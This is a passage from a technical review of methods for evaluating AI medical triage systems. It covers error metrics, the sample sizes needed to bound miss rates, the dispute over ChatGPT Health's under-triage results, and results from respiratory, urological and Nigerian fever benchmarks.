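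When a test uses the triage levels nurses assigned as its reference answers, as *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) does, the nurses' errors affect all these measures. Some cases counted as "under-triage" may be ones that the model triaged correctly and the nurse over-triaged.

#### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa measures how much better the agreement is than chance, and penalises larger disagreements more:

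$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of patients who need level $i$ and get level $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the system gave the same mix of advice at random. The penalty $d_{ij}$ is how many levels apart $i$ and $j$ are. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0.

Kappa is zero for a model that sends everyone to emergency care, as it should be. But it is nearly the same for model A (0.78) and model B (0.79), although A misses ten times as many high-tier patients. The penalty for an error depends only on the distance between the assigned and correct levels of care, so sending a high-tier patient to an appointment counts the same as giving an appointment to someone with a cold. Squaring the distances, a common variation, gives 0.82 for A and 0.84 for B.

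Researchers can choose unequal penalties instead. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026), which screens notes for possible HIV infection, sets a penalty of 1.0 for a missed case, 0.5 for a false alarm, and 0.5 for leaving a true case for a clinician to decide. The penalty for a missed case is only twice that for a false alarm, which implies a referral threshold of 33%. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the paper's own view that the harm of a missed HIV diagnosis far outweighs the cost of an unnecessary test.

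#### Weighted, average and worst-case scores

A severity-weighted error based only on the patient's tier ignores the direction of the error, so it penalizes sending a medium-tier patient home as much as sending that patient to an emergency department. A table that sets a penalty for each combination of correct and actual advice, like those in *IyawoBench v2.0*, avoids this but requires more judgements.

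Scoring an answer's risk by its wording is riskier. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) adds up hand-set weights for phrases such as instructions to change a drug or seek urgent care, without checking whether the advice is right. Correctly telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital therefore raises the risk score. The method also can't detect needed advice that a model leaves out, and Wu and colleagues found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

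The average of the three tiers' accuracies counts each tier equally, but it gives errors in different tiers different weights. One high-tier error lowers the average as much as 45 low-tier errors, because the test included 45 times as many low-tier patients. If the hospital had tested 200 high-tier patients instead of 20, the ratio would be 4.5. Nobody chose these severity weights, which depend on how many patients from each tier happened to be in the test.

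Worst-case scoring rates a system only by its worst tier, so the system can't make up for missed heart attacks by doing well on colds. But a tier with five patients can easily come last because of one unlucky error, and improvements in other tiers don't raise the score.

Worst-case scoring is more useful when a test includes several versions of each case. Suppose one model fails one of the ten versions of every case, and another fails all ten versions of one case in ten. Both average 90%. If a case counts as passed only when the model gets every version right, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 90%. The first model scores lower because its advice on every case depends on how the patient phrases things. Wu and colleagues changed case details that should not have affected the advice, and every model did worse.

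### How many cases a test needs

Model B missed one of 20 high-tier patients and model C missed none, but that is almost no evidence that C is safer. If a system misses a share $p$ of patients, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent patients is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

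The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This "rule of three" is common in drug safety, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For model C's 20 patients, the exact bound is about 14%, so the model could miss one high-tier patient in seven and still have missed none in the test.

To support a miss rate below 1%, a developer therefore needs about 300 independent high-tier cases with no misses. With one miss, the test needs about 475 cases, and with two, about 630. Even a system with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss, so a sensible developer would plan for many more.

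Some common methods for calculating confidence intervals fail when there are no misses. Zhou and Li found no severe under-triage by their four leading language models among 26 emergencies and gave a 95% interval of 0% to 0%. They used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test cases. When those cases contain no misses, the new samples can't contain any either. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 11.5%, close to the exact figure of about 11%. Zhou and Li warn that a rate of zero in so few cases does not guarantee safety.

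Rewriting the same vignette does not solve the problem. A model that misreads one version of a case will probably misread others, so ten versions provide less information than ten patients. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of versions of each case and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same case. Suppose a test has 300 vignettes, made from 30 cases with ten versions each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 vignettes count as about 55 independent cases, and a perfect result supports a miss rate below about 5.5%, not below the 1% that 300 independent cases would support. If all versions of a case always give the same result, the vignettes count as only 30 cases. Wu and colleagues had 100 cases and 1,000 variants, and correctly calculated their intervals by resampling whole cases.

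Finding enough real patients is slow. If 2% of patients are in the high tier, a hospital has to test about 15,000 people to find 300. For lung cancer, at the 0.6% rate in the English trial of chest X-rays, finding 300 would take about 50,000 X-rays. Pooling diseases makes this easier but, as with conformal prediction, the common ones dominate the result. If only five of the 300 patients have a torn aorta and the system recognises all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients.

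Most developers will therefore have to add extra high-tier cases. Zhou and Li found likely emergencies partly by looking for emergency keywords in patients' messages. This is practical, but it favours patients who describe their symptoms in obvious terms. It is more likely to miss patients who describe a heart attack as indigestion, and they may be the hardest to triage.

### What existing tests contain

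Few public benchmarks report how many of their questions concern dangerous diseases. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) counted such questions in six benchmarks of consumer health questions. Two contain search-engine questions, two use data from wearable devices, one contains medical forum posts and one simulated conversations.

The team, all Apple employees, started with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals. GPT-5.2 labelled most of the remaining 18,707 by topic, purpose, risk and 13 other features. The team used simple rules to label the 3,271 wearable-device queries, all as low risk. As a check, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 label 4,967 of the queries, and its risk level matched GPT-5.2's for 86% of them. Two physicians reviewed a sample and judged 97% of the risk labels reasonable.

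Of the 18,707 queries, 72.7% were low risk, 22.7% moderate and 4.6% high. Nearly all of the 857 high-risk queries came from the forum and the simulated conversations. The two search-engine benchmarks had only 15 between them, so a model could score very well on both even if it handled emergencies unsafely.

Only 19 queries (0.10%) mentioned lung cancer and 31 (0.17%) mentioned coronary artery disease. A model that got every lung cancer query wrong would lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Even if a model got all the queries for both diseases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15% for lung cancer and about 10% for coronary artery disease.

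These counts should be interpreted with care. A separate count by topic found 91 queries about lung cancer, which is still less than 0.5%. People with an undiagnosed blocked artery are also more likely to ask about chest pain, the topic of 150 queries, than about coronary artery disease. The risk labels describe how urgent and severe a query sounds, not the disease's tier, which is why only one of the 19 lung cancer queries was labelled moderate or high risk. Many queries were not about triage, and only 6% asked whether or where to seek care.

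Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from these benchmarks whether models do worse on the neglected topics, and they did not test this themselves. They propose that every benchmark publish a profile of its questions, much as clinical trials describe their participants. A count of questions in each risk tier would be a useful part of that profile.

*MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, shows how much a breakdown by disease can reveal. It tested two small language models on 237 artificial doctor-patient conversations covering 12 diseases. The better model, DialoGPT, was right 47.5% of the time. It got every case of dermatitis and 60% of rhinitis cases right, but no cases of coronary heart disease. The dataset was roughly balanced, so each disease probably had about 20 test cases. DialoGPT is far weaker than current models, so these results don't show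 what AI can do now.

### What a tiered report should contain

A hospital should choose its measures, weights and targets before it sees any results. Otherwise a vendor could pick whichever measure favours its product. For example, the vendor of model A could advertise the model's low-tier accuracy, and the vendor of model C could advertise that the model missed no high-tier patients.

The report should then give the results for each tier with the number of patients and an interval. For models A and B, the results with 95% intervals would be:

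| Risk tier | Patients | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 96.7% (95.3–97.7%) | 95.6% (94.0–96.7%) |
| Medium | 80 | 87.5% (78.5–93.1%) | 88.8% (80.0–94.0%) |
| High | 20 | 50.0% (29.9–70.1%) | 95.0% (76.4–99.1%) |

The target should apply to the lower end of the interval. If the hospital requires at least 90% in the high tier, model B has not yet passed, because its true sensitivity could be as low as 76%. It would pass if it got 133 of 140 high-tier patients right, which is also 95%.

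*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also works for groups defined by age or sex. To support a miss rate below 1% in men and women separately, a test needs about 300 high-tier patients of each sex, and dividing each sex into three age groups raises the total to 1,800. Few developers will manage that, but the others can at least publish the wide confidence intervals that come with smaller samples. Older people are a particular concern, since only 4.6% of the queries in the six benchmarks explicitly involved someone aged 65 or over.

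The report should show the full trade-off between missed patients and unnecessary referrals. If a system gives probabilities, the tester can calculate both error rates at every possible threshold and draw a curve. A chatbot that gives only advice provides a single point. Yamin and colleagues ask language models for a probability as well as a decision, which lets them estimate the relative weighting of the two errors that best explains each model's decisions.

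The graph should also show the results of referring everyone and referring nobody, as a decision curve does. Wu and colleagues included a system that does nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model they tested. Zhou and Li plot under-triage against a score that combines several kinds of error, so a reader can't tell how many unnecessary referrals a model made to achieve its low under-triage rate. Plotting the share of high-tier patients missed against unnecessary referrals per 1,000 patients would show this.

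## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over what it showed

In a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, the chatbot under-triaged the patient in 51.6% of its responses to emergencies. Two other research groups have since examined the same cases and offered different explanations. One attributes much of the figure to how the test required the chatbot to answer. The other argues that the chatbot's underlying model could identify the patients in danger, but that the chatbot gave too little weight to missing them.

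### Sixty vignettes in sixteen versions

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York ran the main test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after the launch. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had one vignette with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. Three physicians used published guidelines to choose the correct level of care for each of the 60 vignettes:

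- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book a doctor's appointment for the coming weeks
- C: get seen by a doctor in 24–48 hours
- D: go straight to an emergency department

The physicians assigned a single level to 30 "clear" vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for 30 "edge" vignettes. The physicians' agreement was close (kappa 0.90).

The researchers then varied four details of each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, for example because of insurance. Each detail had two options, which made 16 versions of each vignette and 960 responses in total. In every prompt, the researchers told the chatbot to rely only on the message, explain its answer briefly, state its confidence and choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

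The table shows the results for the clear vignettes.

| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | Not possible |
| B (weeks) | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D (emergency) | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | Not possible | 51.6% |

ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the triage scale and badly at both ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it tends to choose the middle levels, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases. This fits the overall pattern, but the errors at the two ends look quite different when examined closely.

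At the mild end, most errors came from missing information. The chatbot chose home care for 65.6% of these patients when the vignette included test results and for only 4.7% when it did not. For a patient with a sore throat and a slight fever, it recommended home care all 16 times when the vignette included a negative strep test. Without the test, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 responses, because it could not rule out strep. That is over-triage by the physicians' standard, but it is fairly harmless, and the chatbot never sent a patient from this group to an emergency department.

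Including test results in the vignettes did not improve the chatbot's triage of emergencies. It under-triaged 56.2% of them with test results and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Its stated confidence was also barely higher when it was right. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and that difference disappeared in comparisons within the same vignette.

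### Two emergencies behind one percentage

All 64 emergency responses come from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). After reviewers questioned this small sample, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies. They give the results for each scenario in their supplement.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Total |
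|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added) | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |

The 51.6% is the average of 87.5% and 15.6%, so it describes neither disease well. With the four added emergencies, the figure would be 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which diseases the researchers chose.

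The patient with asthma was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the vignette with test results, the patient could breathe out at only 62% of their personal best rate, and their blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. Carbon dioxide usually falls early in an asthma attack because the patient breathes fast, so a raised level can mean that the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing effectively. In one explanation, the chatbot called the level an early warning sign but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the five ketoacidosis errors, the chatbot identified early or mild ketoacidosis but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

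Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. This is plausible, but it rests on only two scenarios. The researchers tested the four added emergencies on 27 January, possibly on a different build of the chatbot. One reviewer pointed out that changing details such as race barely affected the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 128 correct responses count as only four successes, and the true miss rate for such emergencies could be as high as 53%.

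The results also show why tests need to include severe cases of medium-tier diseases. Asthma is in the medium tier of the illustrative list near the start, while stroke and a tear in the aorta would be in the high tier. A regulator that tested ChatGPT Health only on these two high-tier diseases would have found no misses. The scenarios also leave out lung cancer and heart attack, the two diseases that people most often cite to justify a high tier. The closest scenario to a heart attack is new chest pain on exertion, for which the correct answer was C.

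### Reassurance from family and friends

Some vignettes included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its usual one in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 without a remark (3.3%). The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The odds ratio is much larger than the fourfold difference in the raw rates because it compares versions of the same vignette, and for most vignettes the recommendation never changed.

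The remarks did little harm in this test. Some were falsely alarming rather than falsely reassuring, and of the 40 recommendations that changed, with or without a remark, only 21 moved towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or immediately, under-triage was lower with a remark (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

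The test found no significant effect of race, but it was too small to rule one out. The chatbot under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the same group of clear cases. The true difference could be from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them.

The researchers also examined when the chatbot displayed a banner with a crisis line to people who described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results and in none of 16 when it included normal results. Criticism of the multiple-choice format applies less here, since the banner was separate from the letter the chatbot chose.

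### Did the answer format cause the misses?

OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which the company continually updates. Healthcare Brew (2026) also quotes the company as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That disclaimer is a weak defence, because OpenAI designed the product partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician. The objection about typical use is stronger, because few people ask a chatbot to reply with one of four letters, as the study did.

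A peer reviewer raised the same objection before publication and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy's group replied that fixed letters make the scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that they had not tried other wording. They also argued that real users would probably fare worse because their messages are less complete than the vignettes. The ketoacidosis results cast some doubt on that argument, since the chatbot made all five of its errors in those cases when it had more information.

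In March 2026, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney posted an experiment on the effect of the format. It is now the first half of a longer paper by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The researchers gave their own version of the asthma case to five models, 25 times requiring them to choose a letter and 25 times letting them answer in free text.

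| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Across 17 scenarios, the models' accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% when they received ordinary patient messages and answered freely. Asking for a letter answer caused three of the models to make a dangerous error where they had otherwise given correct advice.

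This was only a partial replication. The researchers wrote their own scenarios using language models, and their patient with ketoacidosis, who was vomiting and had gone three days without insulin, was much sicker than the original one. The wider comparison also removed the models' background instructions along with the letters, so it can't isolate the effect of the format. The team also couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, because it was not available in Australia.

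For the second half of the paper, the team gave the 60 original vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. They used the version of each vignette without any remark or barrier to care.

| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
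| Patient-style wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The effect reversed on the original emergencies, where the models did worst when they answered freely. The first version of the paper was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have softened the title and now say their results do not support the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage.

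Much of the 50% probably comes from the scoring. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", so the two language models that graded the answers often recorded this as C, "within 24–48 hours". Every free-text answer scored as under-triage on these emergencies was graded C. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but only one person did the rating, and the sample was small and chosen to include difficult cases.

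Free-text answers also tend to start a conversation, but none of the formats let the patient reply. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important experiment still missing, including from their own work. They also acknowledge that the model generated a new answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

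The physician who checked the answers also disputed the label on the asthma cases, doubting that someone who can still speak in full sentences must go to an emergency department immediately. The three original physicians disagreed, citing asthma guidelines. Without the asthma cases, only five of the 33 misses would remain.

Even so, the format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's results. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, which also had to pick a letter, did so in only 3 of 16 versions. The symptoms-only asthma case was hard for every model. The six chose emergency care in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in none with patient-style wording and free text.

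The team also found that a reassuring remark can affect a model's advice more than the original test suggested. In the symptoms-only ketoacidosis case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight versions without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight versions that included such a remark.

### Looking inside smaller models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (May 2026), Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues looked for the effect of the format inside three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 3. They trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's internal activity. They measured the classifier's success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen non-emergency. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

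The classifier's AUC was 0.95 to 1.00 when it used activity from the case description. When it used activity from just before the answer, the AUC fell to 0.80 to 0.88 for the Gemma models and about 0.5 for Qwen. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format mainly affects a model when it selects its answer, rather than when it reads the case.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers. These models process text from left to right, and the answer options came after the case, so their activity while processing the case had to be almost identical in both formats. The researchers acknowledge this and ran extra checks on which words activated the models' medical features. The Qwen result is also hard to interpret. When Qwen was forced to answer with a letter, it chose an acceptable level for 75% of the cases, so information about urgency must have affected its answer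 in some form that the classifier could not detect.

The format also affected the models differently. On patient-style messages, both Gemma models scored 71.7% in free text, but with letters the smaller one scored 55.0% and the larger one 81.7%. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised the smaller model's score to 69.8%, so most of its difficulty with letters came from their original assignment. A test that uses letters should therefore shuffle them.

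Knowing where an error arises does not necessarily make it easier to fix. When the team altered the internal features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares four ways of correcting triage errors by intervening inside a model. Only one method corrected more errors than it caused, and it corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

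### Unstated cost ratios

A model can judge the danger correctly and still give bad advice if it treats an unnecessary hospital visit as almost as bad as a missed emergency. In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues argued that this explains much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage. The original prompt did not specify how to weigh the two errors, so the chatbot's answers reflected the weighting that came from its training and OpenAI's instructions.

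The researchers estimate this balance without access to the model's internals. First, they ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs. In a separate conversation, they ask what the patient should do. They repeat this for every case and find the probability $t$ above which the model tends to recommend emergency care. Rearranging the formula for the referral threshold gives the implied cost ratio:

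$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of emergency of 5%, 15%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and sends only the patients at 60% and 90% to the emergency department. Its threshold is between 30% and 60%, so it acts as if a missed emergency were 0.7 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If it also sent the patients at 15% and 30%, its threshold would be between 5% and 15%, and it would be acting as if a missed emergency were about 6 to 19 times as bad. Real decisions don't always split cleanly at one probability, so Yamin and colleagues fit a statistical model to find the threshold that best reproduces them.

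They applied this to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 setups. Their main comparison used 64 emergency and 512 non-emergency versions of the original vignettes. The four models in this comparison were very good at ranking patients by danger, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. One was GPT-5-mini, the model behind ChatGPT Health at the time of the test. Yet ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms for about 10% of the other cases. The larger models caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms for 12% to 28%.

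The edge cases in the original test fit this explanation. When the physicians considered both C and D acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time.

The researchers then told the models, in ordinary language, how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than the instructions called for, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed. Hospitals should therefore check whether a model follows the ratio they have chosen.

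Yamin and colleagues point out two limits to their explanation. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. No single cost ratio can account for that shortfall, so the chatbot may not have weighed errors consistently. They also could not rerun ChatGPT Health, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published the chatbot's instructions.

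The result of the prompting experiment is a reason for caution. GPT-5-mini caught more emergencies without the usual rise in false alarms, so the instruction probably did more than change how the model weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. It may also have made the model's decisions more consistent with its probability estimates.

Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, which can make the implied ratio misleading. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to patients whose true risk is 60%, and refers everyone at or above 20%. The implied ratio is 4 to 1, which looks cautious, but the threshold corresponds to a true risk of 60% and a ratio of about 0.7 to 1. The recovered ratio therefore describes how a model's decisions relate to its stated probabilities, and may differ from the balance of harms that patients face. Setting the threshold on local cases, as described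 earlier, avoids some of this problem.

The high AUCs also have the same weakness as the original test, because the 64 emergencies are 16 versions each of the same four vignettes, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. A larger comparison with 640 emergencies gave AUCs from 0.88 to 0.94, but in 448 of those emergencies the physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. Good ranking on these cases is encouraging, but it does not show that the models would rank a wide range of emergencies equally well.

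### Telling the explanations apart

The cost-ratio explanation is the most useful for developers because it accounts for models that rank patients well but refer too few, and it suggests an easy remedy. The answer format clearly affects the measured rate, since the same six models under-triaged the same emergencies in 17% to 50% of responses. But neither the cost ratio nor the answer format explains why ChatGPT Health so often didn't send the asthma patient with worrying test results to the emergency department. It may have failed to recognise a worsening illness, as Ramaswamy and colleagues believe, or OpenAI's instructions may have made it less likely to send people there.

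A better test would use the product itself and hundreds of independent emergencies, for the sample-size reasons given earlier. Researchers would ask for a probability and for advice in separate conversations, with and without stating how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. They would collect the advice both as a triage letter and as free text. Clinicians who did not know the model's letter would then judge how soon a patient who followed the free-text advice would get care. The test should also include pairs of patients who differ only in one sign of deterioration, such as the carbon dioxide levels of two people with asthma.

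| Main cause of under-triage | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Failure to recognise a worsening illness | The stated probability barely rises with carbon dioxide, and a higher cost ratio finds these patients only by adding many false alarms |
| Answer format | Clinicians judge the free-text advice safe for patients whom the letter under-triages, or the scoring turns safe advice into an error |
| Unsuitable cost ratio | The probability rises as it should, and stating a higher ratio sends more of these patients to emergency care in both formats |

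More than one of these results could appear at once, and the mix would probably differ between diseases. Adding scripted replies would show whether a chatbot that first asks about carbon dioxide or ketones gives the right advice once it has the answer. Only OpenAI could run this test on the January version of ChatGPT Health, if it has kept a copy.

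## Results of other AI triage tests at each level of risk

The main comparison in the ChatGPT Health test had only two emergency scenarios, but researchers have since tested newer models on many more. In two studies from autumn 2026, the models missed 0% to 22% of the emergencies. Some of that variation comes from the choice of cases and the scoring.

### Respiratory and urological emergencies

The most direct comparison of high-risk and low-risk cases comes from Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 in each of three risk groups. High-risk questions described someone who should call an ambulance or go straight to an emergency department. Low-risk questions called for a routine appointment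 or self-care. The chatbots answered in their own words, so the one-letter format that may have affected ChatGPT Health could not have affected their answers.

| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable answers, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable answers, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Under-triage, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |

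An acceptable answer had to be accurate and safe, mention the essential warning signs and recommend care that was urgent enough. All three chatbots did worst on the high-risk questions. But that group had only 50 questions, so the true under-triage rate could be anywhere from 3% to 19% for ChatGPT-5.5 and from 13% to 35% for Grok 4.1.

The under-triage figures may also be too low. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable triage advice on 42 of the 50 high-risk questions and under-triaged four. The other four answers can't be over-triage, because the scale has nothing above emergency care, so they should be ones with no clear recommendation. But Xiao and colleagues count only two such answers from ChatGPT-5.5 in the whole test, and the figures for the other two chatbots are also inconsistent. A more cautious measure is the share of high-risk questions without acceptable triage advice, which was 16% for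 ChatGPT-5.5, 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 38% for Grok 4.1.

These risk groups are based on urgency, not on the tier of a disease. The share of acceptable answers was 85% to 95% on 20 questions about lung nodules and lung cancer screening, but only 57% to 77% on 30 questions about acute symptoms and emergencies. If a hospital tested a chatbot on a high-tier disease with questions like those about lung cancer, it could get reassuring results without testing any emergencies.

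Results were much better for urological emergencies, such as a twisted testicle that has lost its blood supply. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 vignettes, 25 of them emergencies, and gave each to six models three times on 15 August 2026. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol and Ant Afu, a Chinese health assistant, recommended emergency care for every emergency in every run. Kimi 3.0 failed to do so at least once for one emergency, and Claude Opus 4.8 for three.

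The models were less accurate on the mildest cases, identifying 52% to 88% of those that needed only observation at home. Most of the mistakes were unnecessary appointments, since the models sent at most 4% of non-emergency cases to an emergency department.

The studies' different scales probably explain part of the gap between their results. On the five-level respiratory scale, telling an emergency patient to see a doctor the same day counted as under-triage. The urology scale had only three levels, with nothing between emergency care and a routine appointment. Many of the urological emergencies also have distinctive symptoms. A model that catches all 25 emergencies could still have a true miss rate of up to 11%.

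One of Claude's misses resembles the asthma errors in the ChatGPT Health test. The patient was 58, had diabetes and a low fever, and had noticed numbness and swelling between the genitals and the anus. These can be early signs of Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs surgery. Claude attributed the numbness partly to nerve damage from diabetes and suggested a clinic visit "today or tomorrow". It advised emergency care only for a fever above 38.5 °C, spreading swelling or substantial pain. Both urologists who graded the answers thought this could delay life-saving treatment.

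A chatbot can also give dangerous advice while recommending the right level of care. For a patient whose foreskin was trapped behind a badly swollen, discoloured glans, Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended emergency care but also explained how to push the foreskin back by hand. The urologists judged this unsafe because repeated failed attempts could delay treatment. DeepSeek identified every emergency in the test, but eight of its 150 answers contained dangerous errors, the highest number for any model. Sensitivity for emergencies therefore does not fully measure the safety of a chatbot that also gives advice on what to do at home.

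### When caution looks like skill

Community health workers in Nigeria have to decide which feverish patients need a hospital. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), the first version of the Nigerian benchmark described earlier, tested six models on 200 invented patients with fever. None of the models advised treating any of the 100 most urgent patients at the clinic, so all six scored 100% for safety.

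That result is weaker than it sounds, because the safety measure counts everything except "treat here" as safe. Two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, scored 100% even though they almost never gave an answer that the scoring software could read and got two and one of the 200 cases right, respectively.

The other four models may simply have been cautious. A program that always answered "refer now" would be right for 50% of the cases, which is better than Llama 3.3 70B (43%) and Llama 3.1 8B (39%), but worse than Llama 4 Scout (59.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (67.5%). Gabriel and colleagues did not measure how many mild cases the models referred unnecessarily, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish clinical judgement from a tendency to refer. Gabriel also founded a triage product that runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first.

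Evidence from September 2026 suggests that over-caution is common. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. However, the models were fairly old. The best, GPT-4o, matched the reference answer 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the physicians.

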